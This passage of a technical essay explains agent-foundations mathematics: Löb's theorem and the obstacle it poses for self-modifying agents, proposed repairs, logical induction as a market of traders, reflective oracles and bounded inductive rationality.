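Agents that rely on proofs do better, because a proof can establish something about all of a successor's actions without listing them. In a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered agents that act only when they have proved that an action is safe. Let $T$ be the axioms and rules that an agent uses for its proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement that $T$ proves $\varphi$. Now suppose that the agent, which we can call the parent, considers building a successor that also uses $T$. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that for every action $a$,

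$$\text{the successor does } a \;\rightarrow\; \Box\,\text{Safe}(a)$$

The parent needs a slightly different conclusion, that if the successor does $a$, then $a$ really is safe. To reach it, the parent must be able to prove $\Box\,\text{Safe}(a) \rightarrow \text{Safe}(a)$, which means that if $T$ proves $a$ is safe, then $a$ is safe.

This step looks harmless to a person who trusts $T$. But *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, stresses that what matters here is what the system can prove about itself, which may be less than what we believe about it from outside. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that for any statement $\varphi$,

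$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". So $T$ can prove "if I prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can prove $\varphi$ anyway.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence $L$ that amounts to "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $\varphi$". Gödel showed how to write such sentences in arithmetic.

1. Suppose that $T$ proves $L$. Then $T$ proves what $L$ states, which is $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$.
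2. Whenever $T$ proves something, it also proves that it has done so. So $T$ proves $\Box L$, and with step 1 it proves $\varphi$.
3. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside $T$, so $T$ proves $\Box L \rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
4. Now add the assumption that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. With step 3, this gives $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$.
5. But $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$ is just what $L$ states, so $T$ has proved $L$.
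6. $T$ therefore also proves $\Box L$, and by step 4 it proves $\varphi$.

Let $a$ be the action of burning down the laboratory. If the parent can prove that $\Box\,\text{Safe}(a) \rightarrow \text{Safe}(a)$, then by Löb's theorem it can prove that burning down the laboratory is safe, without considering the fire's effects. If it can prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for every statement $\varphi$, it can prove that 0 equals 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, is the special case of Löb's theorem where $\varphi$ is a contradiction.

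This happens even when the successor isn't an improvement. Weaver (2013) noted in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that a machine in this position can't affirm that its own reasoning is sound before the modification, let alone after it.

### Ways round the obstacle

One repair is to give the successor weaker axioms. A theory that extends $T$ can prove that $T$ is consistent, so a parent with the stronger theory can trust a successor that uses $T$. But that successor needs a weaker successor of its own, and the sequence ends after finitely many generations. Starting with a theory that has infinitely many weaker ones below it doesn't help, because the first successor must use one of those, and each has only finitely many below it.

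Weakening a theory's axioms also limits what it can prove. In the mathematical hydra game, a monster grows new heads when the player cuts one off, but the player always wins eventually. Peano arithmetic can prove this for any particular height of hydra, but not for all heights at once. A theory that adds the assumption that Peano arithmetic's proofs are sound can prove it for all heights.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which successors don't get weaker, but both have strange side effects. In one, each theory in an endless sequence has axioms stating that whatever the next theory proves is true. These axioms alone are inconsistent, because adding one to every index turns a proof in the first theory into a proof in the second, so the first theory proves that whatever it proves itself is true. They therefore made the $n$th theory's axioms about the next one conditional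 on $n$ not encoding a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. Each theory can check this condition for any given number but can't prove it for all numbers, which blocks the shift in index and keeps the theories consistent. But the first theory also proves that if the condition always held, the shift would go through and produce a contradiction. So it proves that the condition fails for some number, and thus that standard set theory is inconsistent, a belief few people would want an AI to start from.

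The other construction puts an unknown whole number into the axioms. The parent may rely on the successor's proofs as long as this number is above zero, and the number falls by one with each generation. Viewed from outside, the number could be as large as we like. The agent never learns its value, and it isn't clear what an agent would mean by believing in such a number.

The post *A simple model of the Löbstacle* notes that the strongest such repairs lead to inconsistency, while weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. For example, suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. It proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job for tomorrow. Each successor has the same design and reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

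Other attempts require less trust or change the logic. Weaver suggested allowing the second agent only to prove theorems for the first, not to act, or restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) starts from the rules that Löb's proof needs, including the one in step 2. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences, and offers two logics that avoid this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in the agent's successor over a limited period.

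A more basic objection is that the problem may not matter, because software engineers routinely prove facts about programs even though no general method can do so for every program. That is a fair point about compilers or control software, but those programs don't act on proofs from the same system that engineers use to check them. MIRI conceded that real agents would probably not base their behaviour entirely on proofs, and defended proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Yudkowsky allowed that the obstacle might be an artefact of the logical setup. If so, he thought, somebody should show how an agent that reasons with probabilities escapes it.

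*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up that challenge. Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, but he hadn't shown that any agent reasoning this way would leave its own design unchanged. The 2025 paper sketches proofs that some would. Its agents follow updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation.

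The first proof concerns an agent that makes a single choice of how to respond to every situation it could meet. Demski and colleagues assume that an agent's reward depends on what it does, not on how it thinks. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is then an equally good policy that produces the same behavior without it. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They found this unsatisfying because an agent that chooses only once has no later self to trust.

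The next agent Demski and colleagues considered chooses one response at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too. Demski and colleagues could prove that this agent won't modify itself if they assumed that such situations never arise, but then the agent's trust in itself would come directly from the assumption, so they rejected that result as well.

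Their last theorem has the agent reason about its own decision rule. For any situation $o$ and any self-modifying action $a_m$ available there,

$$E(u \mid \pi^*(o)=a_m) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A_{-m}} E(u \mid \pi^*(o)=a)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the agent's policy, $E(u \mid \dots)$ is the utility it expects if it responds in the stated way, and $A_{-m}$ contains the actions that leave its design unchanged. The inequality means that the agent never expects more utility from modifying itself than from the best alternative. The agent knows that its later choices will follow the same rule but doesn't know what they will be, as the Vingean principle requires.

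This result still needs strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one response. The agent must also know how good its best later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they admit that it nearly violates the Vingean principle.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes that assumption. If the agent's estimate of its later choice may be wrong by some amount $\varepsilon$, self-modification can look better than the alternatives by at most $\varepsilon$. For an agent that keeps learning, the average error shrinks towards zero. The main version of the result still assumes that the agent's responses in different situations are statistically independent. Without this assumption, the agent has to accept a weaker kind of optimality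 or commit itself to exploring. The successor problem remains open, but researchers can now say much more precisely what is missing.

### Two ways to miss the hard part

Unbounded analysis can fail by simplifying away the confusing part of a problem, as the exact simulation did in the first attempt. We wanted to know how an agent can trust something it can't fully predict, but we let the agent predict everything. As with the breakable scoring box, the program was complete but solved a different problem. Yudkowsky's remedy is to name what the simplification removed and make it a desideratum, as Demski and colleagues did after each of their first two theorems.

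The other failure is to keep the confusing part but hide it in a term that nobody can compute. AIXI, for instance, can't represent actions that damage its own hardware, such as dropping an anvil on itself. A theorist could add to its formula a term for "the expected utility of all effects on the agent's own processing". The formula would then seem to cover anvils, but a programmer still couldn't use it to calculate what an anvil would do to the agent.

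Yudkowsky imagined a programmer writing a chess program around the "ideal goodness" of each move, before anyone had thought of searching through possible games. The programmer writes the code that displays the board and accepts the opponent's moves, and uses random numbers for goodness until there is time to write that part. The programmer discovers only at the end that nobody knows how to write it. Yudkowsky thought that people who had been through this once could learn to notice such a gap sooner by trying to write out the program on a whiteboard.

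Yudkowsky gave the same warning sign for both failures, that the paper was too easy to write. A paper with a hidden term should also leave the key problem seeming as opaque to the reader as before. These signs are useful but don't reveal every failure. The endless sequence of theories took considerable skill to construct and still produced an agent that would reject set theory. Nobody can run the code either, which Yudkowsky acknowledged makes both conceptual and factual errors easier to miss.

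### Starting from limited resources

In the LessWrong discussion of Soares's post, Cannell suggested that assuming unlimited computing power might make a problem harder. Theorists would naturally try to predict the world far into the future, where the possibilities multiply exponentially, and would then have to say how good each one is. He thought it might be easier to start with a small model of the world and a simple set of values and extend both together. Children manage something like this, and their DNA doesn't have room for a full set of adult values.

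Soares replied that if you have lots of computing power, "you can always just… not use it." He is logically right that extra power can't make a solvable problem unsolvable, since any program that runs on a small computer also runs on a large one. Cannell explained that he had meant the difficulty of thinking of the right program. For example, the right way to simulate an infinite universe may be a program whose running time doesn't depend on the universe's size, as in some computer games, but someone with an enormous computer has little reason to look for such a program.

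Kaj Sotala, the commenter who traced the puzzle about vanishing carbon atoms to the picture of an AI with one true model of the world, made the same point about where theorists look. He added that a limited machine would already have goals defined in terms of its coarser models, and would build more detailed models to serve those goals, focusing mostly on the details that mattered for them. Sotala expected ordinary AI research to solve the version of the puzzle that remains for such a machine. If it does, the problem fails Soares's filter for uncrowded problems.

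Soares's reply doesn't answer this objection, because an assumption can misdirect people without making anything impossible. But we can check whether a particular puzzle depends on unlimited computation. Computing power doesn't appear in the theorem about when Alice's concepts must reappear in Bob's model, so at least part of the question about world models remains when computation is limited. Some form of the Löbian obstacle remains too. *Math for AI safety* cites a bounded version of Löb's theorem for programs that look only for proofs up to a certain length. The effect returns once that length is large enough, so restricting the agent to shorter proofs isn't enough to remove the obstacle.

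Cannell preferred approximations, and he thought that people find good ones by experiment. He took computer graphics as his model, where programs rest on a few simple principles but a full system has many special cases for different kinds of pattern. The trade-offs are too complicated for anyone to prove that a new technique is better than an old one, so people try it and see. His proposal to breed from the safest of many childlike AIs applied the same method to safety.

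For the successor problem, this means testing each successor before approving it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers an automatic test that examines a current program and a proposed replacement, and always stops with a verdict. If there is no limit on how long the replacement may run, no such test can approve every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a replacement that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test approves it and well if the test rejects it. Letting the test use random numbers doesn't help, even if it may be wrong a third of the time.

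The guarantee returns if running time is limited and the candidates form a known, finite list, because the check can then run them all. But it applies only to the score within that limit. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the limited score and lowers the true one. They designed the chain to do this, so it isn't evidence of how often real systems drift in this way. Their impossibility result also doesn't rule out a cautious check that avoids all the bad successors by rejecting some good ones too. Still, the chain shows that a long record of passed tests can't by itself establish that the successors are improving.

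In the 1990s the computer scientist Stuart Russell worked out a more formal way to start from limited resources. He called an agent calculatively rational if it would eventually arrive at the choice that was best when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every possible game meets this standard, and in a real match it would run out of time before its first move. Russell preferred bounded optimality, which asks for the best program that a given machine can run:

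$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E, U)$$

Here $L_M$ is the set of programs that fit on machine $M$, and $V$ is the average value of a utility function $U$ when program $l$ runs on that machine in the environments $E$. Time spent thinking counts against a program because the environment keeps changing in the meantime. The best program may look nothing like a cut-down version of the exhaustive search, which supports Cannell's doubts about approximating an ideal.

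Russell's definition doesn't assume the agent has unlimited computation, but somebody still has to supply $U$. The rules of chess provide it for a chess program. A designer who can observe the outcome directly could measure $U$ for the diamond machine during testing, but the machine would still need the missing function that finds diamond in its own predictions.

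## Finding a solution that ignores cost: two problems that moved from Class 2 to Class 1

Researchers have written down solutions to two problems that were in Class 2 when Soares published his post, though nobody has written the function that the diamond machine lacks. The first problem is how to assign a probability to a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or refuted. The second is how an agent can predict agents as powerful as itself. Neither solution limits how much computation it can use.

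### Uncertainty about mathematics

You can know exactly which program a computer is running and still be unsure what it will print. You may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss you didn't see. Or you may know the input but not have worked out the result, for instance because the program prints whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even. Thinking alone could remove the second kind of uncertainty, which researchers call logical uncertainty, but not the first. Soares and Fallenstein made logical uncertainty one of four topics in the part of their agenda about reliable agents.

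Probability theory has good rules for the coin but none for the digit. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, so you have to be at least as sure of it as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. If it is false, you have to be just as sure that it is false. The sensible answer of 10 per cent breaks the law either way. A program that obeyed the law throughout arithmetic would have to give every provable statement a probability of 1 and every refutable one a probability of 0, and no program can tell the two apart in every case.

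The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950. Later writers proposed applying the law only after someone has proved that A implies B. That allows a reasoner to be unsure before there is a proof, but it doesn't determine what the probability should be until then.

Assuming unlimited computing power would sidestep the problem, because a big enough computer could simply calculate the digit. That would be the same mistake as letting an agent simulate its successor exactly. The theorists therefore required their reasoner to give sensible probabilities before each proof arrives, and made the proofs arrive slowly, but put no limit on how long it can take to work out those probabilities.

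The harder part was saying what "sensible" means. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 desiderata from decades of work and found that some of them conflict. For example, one might want a reasoner to approach certainty that a general law is true as it checks more and more cases and finds no exception. In 2013 Hutter and others defined probabilities with this property, but Sawin and Demski showed that no program can even approximate them. Other desiderata are too easy to meet. A program that answers "no proof" until it finds one will eventually be right about every theorem, but it is no help before then.

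### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues, a MIRI team that included Soares and Taylor, treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 per cent. The reasoner must buy or sell at its own prices. Each day it publishes new prices, and a slow proof-finding program adds to the list of proved statements.

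The traders in this market are programs. On day $n$, a trader produces a rule that sets how much of each share to buy or sell based on that day's prices and earlier ones. The time this takes must grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$. A trader doesn't have to evaluate whether a statement is true. For instance, if a statement and its double negation have different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper share and sell the more expensive one.

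To measure a trader's gains before all the proofs are in, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every plausible world. This is any way of marking statements true or false that fits what has been proved so far and the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". Let $T_i(\mathbb{P})$ be the trade on day $i$ at prices $\mathbb{P}$, and let $\mathbb{W}$ give its value in a particular world. The trader exploits the market if the values

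$$\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i(\mathbb{P})\Big)$$

have a lower limit but no upper limit, taken over all days $n$ and all worlds still plausible on day $n$. In other words, the trader risks a fixed amount and can gain without limit. Suppose that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. Until the proof appears it might lose everything it has spent, but from then on it gains 50 cents a day forever.

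A trader can profit even if no one ever proves or disproves the statements it bets on. Suppose it buys ten shares in one statement at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. If the proof-finder then proves that at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

A logical inductor is any computable sequence of market prices that meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market. The criterion weakens a condition from an old argument for probability theory, that a rational person's betting odds should never allow a bookmaker a certain profit. A bookmaker could make that profit by knowing one mathematical fact that the person doesn't, so the person would need to know all of mathematics to be safe. The logical induction criterion only requires safety against bookmakers who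 also have limited computing time.

### Finding the prices

The prices depend on the traders' orders, and the orders depend on the prices, which can cause a problem. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader buys the statement below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above, there is no price at which the trader does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require every trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so that between a price where a trader buys and one where it sells, there is a price where it does neither.

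Their algorithm has four parts:

1. List all the polynomial-time traders. To do this, pair every program with every polynomial, and stop a program that exceeds the time its polynomial allows.
2. Give each trader a budget, and scale down any order that could take its losses past that budget in a plausible world.
3. Combine the traders into one large firm, giving less weight to those further down the list. The $k$th trader with a budget of $b$ dollars has a weight of $2^{-k-b}$, and the firm includes every trader with every whole-dollar budget. The $k$th trader joins on day $k$.
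4. Find prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing in any world.

The last part applies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to a rule that raises the price of every share the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of every share it wants to sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the firm's orders change continuously with prices, the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit whatever turns out to be true. The algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to such a set of prices that the firm can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. The firm's total gain therefore never reaches $1. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the firm could too, because it owns a fixed fraction of that trader's bets once the trader has joined, and the other traders' total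 losses are limited.

A distant digit of π shows how the prices come out. Suppose that each day's statement is "this digit is a 7", for a different and very remote digit. For simplicity, suppose also that there are only two traders, with weights of 1/2 and 1/4. At a price of $p$ dollars, trader A orders $10(0.10-p)$ shares, so it buys below 10 cents and sells above. Trader B orders $10(0.50-p)$ shares, as if a 7 were as likely as not. The firm's order is

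$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10(0.10-p)+\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 10(0.50-p)=1.75-7.5p$$

which is zero when $p$ is about 23 cents. At that price the two traders' weighted orders cancel out. If one digit in ten is a 7, B is paying 23 cents for shares worth 10 cents on average, and it loses about 36 cents a day. Eventually its budget runs out and its orders disappear. The price then moves to 10 cents, where A stops trading. A made money along the way, but it came out of B's budget, so A's gains end too and it hasn't exploited the market. If there were a quick way to tell which digits were more likely to be 7s, some trader further down the list would use it, and the prices would come to reflect it.

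### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet two of the 17 desiderata: a program can compute the probabilities, and no efficient trader can exploit them. They then proved that ten others follow. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed. For example, if the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must settle. The final prices obey the laws of probability, and they stay strictly between $0 and $1 for statements that nobody can prove or refute.

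The most important results concern probabilities before the proofs arrive. Write $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ for the price of statement $\varphi$ on day $n$, and suppose that some fast program lists statements $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ that are all provable. Then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)\to 1$$

however long the proofs are. Suppose that a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. A logical inductor will come to give a probability near 1 to "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input $n$" by day $n$, even if running the program would take vastly longer. The probabilities of the three possible answers will also come to add up to about 1, even while it can't tell which answer is right. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

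A day is a step in the calculation and has no fixed length, so "by day $n$" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. The algorithm may do more work on day $n$ than it would take to prove the statement outright. But the theorem also covers statements whose proofs grow faster than the algorithm's running time, and the algorithm reaches its conclusions about those before it could have proved them.

If no efficient method can predict which statements in a sequence are true better than by using the overall frequency of true ones, a logical inductor's probabilities approach that frequency. This is why it gives 10 per cent to each possible value of a remote digit of π. A logical inductor also comes to expect that programs that never stop won't stop within any computable number of steps, even when nobody can prove that they never stop. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant,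 Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) also shows that its final probability for any string of observations is at least a fixed fraction of Solomonoff's, and that it gives positive probability to some infinite sequences that Solomonoff induction rules out.

A logical inductor can also have accurate beliefs about itself. Take the statement "on day $n$, this statement has a probability below 80 per cent". If its probability is clearly below 80 per cent, the statement is true and traders buy, and if it is clearly above, the statement is false and they sell. The price therefore approaches 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be above or below. Although Löb's theorem limits what a proof system can prove about its own soundness, a logical inductor can trust its later beliefs in a probabilistic sense. Roughly, given that it will later assign a statement a probability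 above 95 per cent, it already assigns the statement a probability of at least 95 per cent.

"Logical Induction" (2016) moved a large part of logical uncertainty into Class 1. Before then, people could list the properties they wanted in a reasoner, but they couldn't write a program that had most of them at once. The paper's algorithm is an ordinary program that needs no oracle and computes each day's prices in finite time. In this respect it is a more complete solution than Solomonoff induction, which no program can carry out exactly.

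Garrabrant and colleagues called it a partial solution, and it doesn't meet several of their desiderata. Neither the algorithm nor its user can focus its computation on a particular question, such as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. It also isn't guaranteed to give good answers about what would follow if a false statement were true. In 1993 a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of an unexpected kind. Now that the theorem has been proved, strict logic allows anything to follow from its being false. Agents need good answers to such questions because a program that compares its possible actions has to work out what would happen if it did something that, as a matter of logic, it won't do. Nobody had a program that was known to answer these questions well, so that part of the problem stayed in Class 2.

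### The price of the solution

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm's running time as "abysmal" but give no figure for it. The running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and tries out the prices. The more traders the algorithm has to satisfy, the slower it is. Using only traders that run in linear time would make it faster but worse at finding patterns.

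They also proved that no program can compute a general deadline for learning. Suppose a program could name, for every statement and every margin of error, a day after which the price must be within that margin of $1 if the statement is provable. You could then find out whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the statement is provable, the search will find the proof. If it isn't, its price will settle below $1 and eventually miss a deadline. You would get an answer in every case, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible. This proof applies to every logical inductor, so a better algorithm can't avoid the problem.

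*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited resources can do, and no usable estimate of how much computation such a reasoner needs for a given task. Someone worried about what a powerful system might figure out would most want the upper limit.

### Predicting an equal

AIXI can't predict a second AIXI, because it only considers computable hypotheses and AIXI isn't computable. Adding AIXI to the list of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because the agent that does best against the longer list is a new agent, more powerful than anything on the list, so it is missing too. Halting oracles come in levels for much the same reason.

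A shorter list doesn't help either. Suppose two people repeatedly play matching pennies, a game in which each shows heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Each believes the other is following some repeating pattern, so the best response is to work out the pattern and exploit it. But someone who does this isn't following a repeating pattern, so both players are wrong about each other from the start.

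Game theorists have studied this difficulty since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that a player that learns from experience will come to predict the others if its beliefs contain a grain of truth. This means that its beliefs give some positive probability to what the others really do. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best responses to uncertainty about which strategies in that class the others are using. Very small classes are easy to find. For example, everyone may already play an equilibrium and know it, but then there is nothing left to learn. For larger classes, theorists mostly proved impossibility results.

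### Reflective oracles

In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced a device that avoids the levels. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question names such a program, which prints 0 or 1 and may use random numbers, and a probability $p$. The question is whether the program prints 1 with a probability above $p$. For programs that always stop, the rules are

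$$\Pr(\text{prints }1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{yes},\qquad \Pr(\text{prints }1)<p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{no}$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. If a program may run forever, the oracle answers as if the probability that it never halts belonged to one output or the other.

The random answers remove the usual contradiction. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will print 1 with a probability above 0.7, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answers "yes", the program always prints 0, and if it always answers "no", the program always prints 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" 30 per cent of the time, the program prints 1 with a probability of exactly 0.7, which is the borderline case where random answers are allowed. A fixed-point argument, similar to the one that sets the prices in logical induction,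 shows that one oracle can follow the rules for all programs at once. In both constructions, self-reference causes no contradiction because nothing can react to an arbitrarily small difference in a probability.

An agent can use such an oracle to choose its actions. In matching pennies, it asks the oracle about a program that prints 1 with a probability above one half exactly when heads has the higher expected reward. If the oracle's answers made one player favour heads even slightly, the other player would have a definite best response. The first player would then do better by playing tails, so the answers would be wrong. The answers are consistent only if both players find heads and tails equally good and each shows heads half the time. Game theorists had long known this equilibrium, and here it results from two agents each trying to do as well as possible.

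In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to give the first solution to the grain of truth problem for a rich class of strategies. The class consists of the strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out. It contains every computable strategy, as well as best responses to every reasonable set of beliefs about the class itself. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, corrected and extended this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025).

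The 2016 paper dealt mainly with players who don't know the rules of their game. It relied on Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the agent try actions that it would otherwise avoid because of a mistaken belief. But Kalai and Lehrer had asked about ordinary Bayesian players in a known game. Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper didn't state or prove that case fully correctly, and they supply the proof. When such players repeat a known game forever, with beliefs that cover the class, their play approaches an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. With Thompson sampling, the same happens in any computable game, even if the players have to discover the rules. Wyeth and colleagues also construct an agent that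 makes consistent predictions about its own future actions.

No program can be a reflective oracle, but Wyeth and colleagues show that a program can approximate at least one reflective oracle as closely as anyone likes. This oracle therefore satisfies Taylor's rule that an unbounded solution should be a limit of bounded ones, although nobody running the approximation can tell how close it is.

So theorists can now write down an agent like AIXI whose hypotheses include other agents of its own kind. But the solution depends on all the agents using the same oracle. Many games have more than one equilibrium (two drivers who meet on a road can both keep left or both keep right), and the shared oracle in effect chooses one for all the agents. Agents that built their own approximations separately would need some other way to agree. Like AIXI, the agents are also still outside the world they act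 on. How an agent should reason from inside its world is still a Class 2 problem, and so is how it can trust a more powerful successor.

### Choosing with limited resources

Logical induction provides beliefs but no rule for acting on them. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a related criterion for choices. It applies to an agent that faces an endless series of decisions and tries to get the most from each one, without considering its effect on later ones.

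The first example is a choice between a guaranteed 60 cents and a bet that pays $1 if the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π is 1. Standard decision theory can only recommend calculating the digit. Most people would take the 60 cents, and the new theory is meant to explain why that choice is rational.

Each time it chooses, the agent also estimates the reward it will get. It considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The theory makes two demands. On average and in the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed what it actually gets. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice, and may go on rejecting it only if the tests turn out badly enough. If $M$ is the set of times when the agent tests a hypothesis, $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and $h_t$ is the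 reward promised, the hypothesis has a record of

$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-h_t)$$

up to time $T$. To keep rejecting the hypothesis forever, the agent needs this record to fall without limit.

Now suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a bet on a new remote binary digit of π and a guaranteed payment, which varies from one decision to the next. One hypothesis recommends the payment and promises exactly that amount. Taking the payment always earns what was promised, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high as the payment. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 50 cents. If nobody can predict the digits, the bet earns more than that on average, so the estimate must also eventually be close to 50 cents or more. Because the agent's estimates can't be too high on average, it must actually earn those amounts. It can only do that by nearly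 always taking the payment when it is above 50 cents and the bet when it is below.

The same reasoning solves a problem that an all-knowing agent cannot. The agent can take a certain 50 cents, or choose a box that contains $1 only if the agent's program takes the 50 cents. If the agent knew it would take the 50 cents, it would know the box was full and choose the box instead, but if it knew it would choose the box, it would know the box was empty and take the 50 cents. No agent can therefore know the value of both options and choose the better one. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the contradiction because their agent never has to say what the other option would have paid. A hypothesis that recommends taking the 50 cents and promises that amount is always correct, while the box is empty whenever the agent chooses it, so the agent learns to take the 50 cents.

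This is closer to a bounded solution than logical induction is. The hypotheses can be all the programs that run within a chosen time limit, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent with limited computing power can then meet the criterion. But when such agents play against each other, the theory allows almost any pattern of play that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, two such agents may or may not learn to cooperate.

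### Whether a guarantee in the limit is worth anything

All these results concern what happens eventually. Real reasoners stop after a finite time, so a critic can fairly ask whether the theorems apply to them at all.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you change its prices on any finite number of days, which strengthens the objection. You could set every price to zero for the first trillion days and it would still meet the criterion. So you can't infer anything about a system's beliefs on a particular day from the fact that it meets the criterion.

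Watching the system may not help much either. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of statements divided into blocks, each ten times as long as the last. Every statement in a block is true if a certain remote digit of π is even. A reasoner that can't predict those digits should give each statement a probability of 50 per cent. If a billion statements in a row then turn out true, its record will look terrible, even though it made no avoidable mistake.

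One answer is that the critic is asking for too much, because no computable deadline can cover every statement. Oesterheld and colleagues add that no theory could give the best way to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or the odds to offer on Goldbach's conjecture. That is why they require an agent to learn the right odds on digits of π but not to start with them. This is a good reply to a critic who wants a deadline for every statement, but not to one who wants a deadline only for a narrow class of statements, where one may well exist. The 2016 paper left the trade-off between running time and speed of learning as an open problem.

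It is also possible to get a guarantee for finite times by looking at the algorithm itself, which satisfies more than the criterion. The firm's total gain is always below $1, and the other traders' weighted losses can't come to more than $2. It follows that the $k$th trader on the list, with a budget of $b$ dollars, can never gain more than

$$3\cdot 2^{\,k+b}$$

dollars in any plausible world from the trades it makes on day $k$ and later. The guarantee doesn't cover its earlier trades, because it hasn't joined the firm yet. The guarantee limits how much a trader can gain from mistakes in the prices, though not when those mistakes happen, so it doesn't conflict with the proof that there are no deadlines.

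The limit is far too large to be useful. For the twentieth trader with a budget of $1, gains are limited to about $6.3 million. If that trader gains 10 cents on each wrongly priced share, it could buy about 63 million of them before reaching the limit. A trader that used an interesting piece of mathematics would be much further down the list, and each step down doubles the limit. The objection is therefore right about what an engineer could do with the theorems today. But the problem is now the size of the limit, which someone could reduce by choosing better weights or considering fewer traders.

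Garrabrant and colleagues suggested an experiment of this kind, in which researchers would choose a narrow subject and a small collection of fast traders, then use standard approximation methods to find nearly stable prices. They didn't know whether the result would handle logical patterns well.

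## Making an unbounded solution run: AIXI and debate

The experiment that Garrabrant and colleagues suggested is a way to bound logical induction, which means turning it into something that a real computer can run. People do this in four main ways:

- They restrict the hypotheses to a family small enough to handle. Theorems about the full method often still hold within the family, but they can fail badly if the truth lies outside it.
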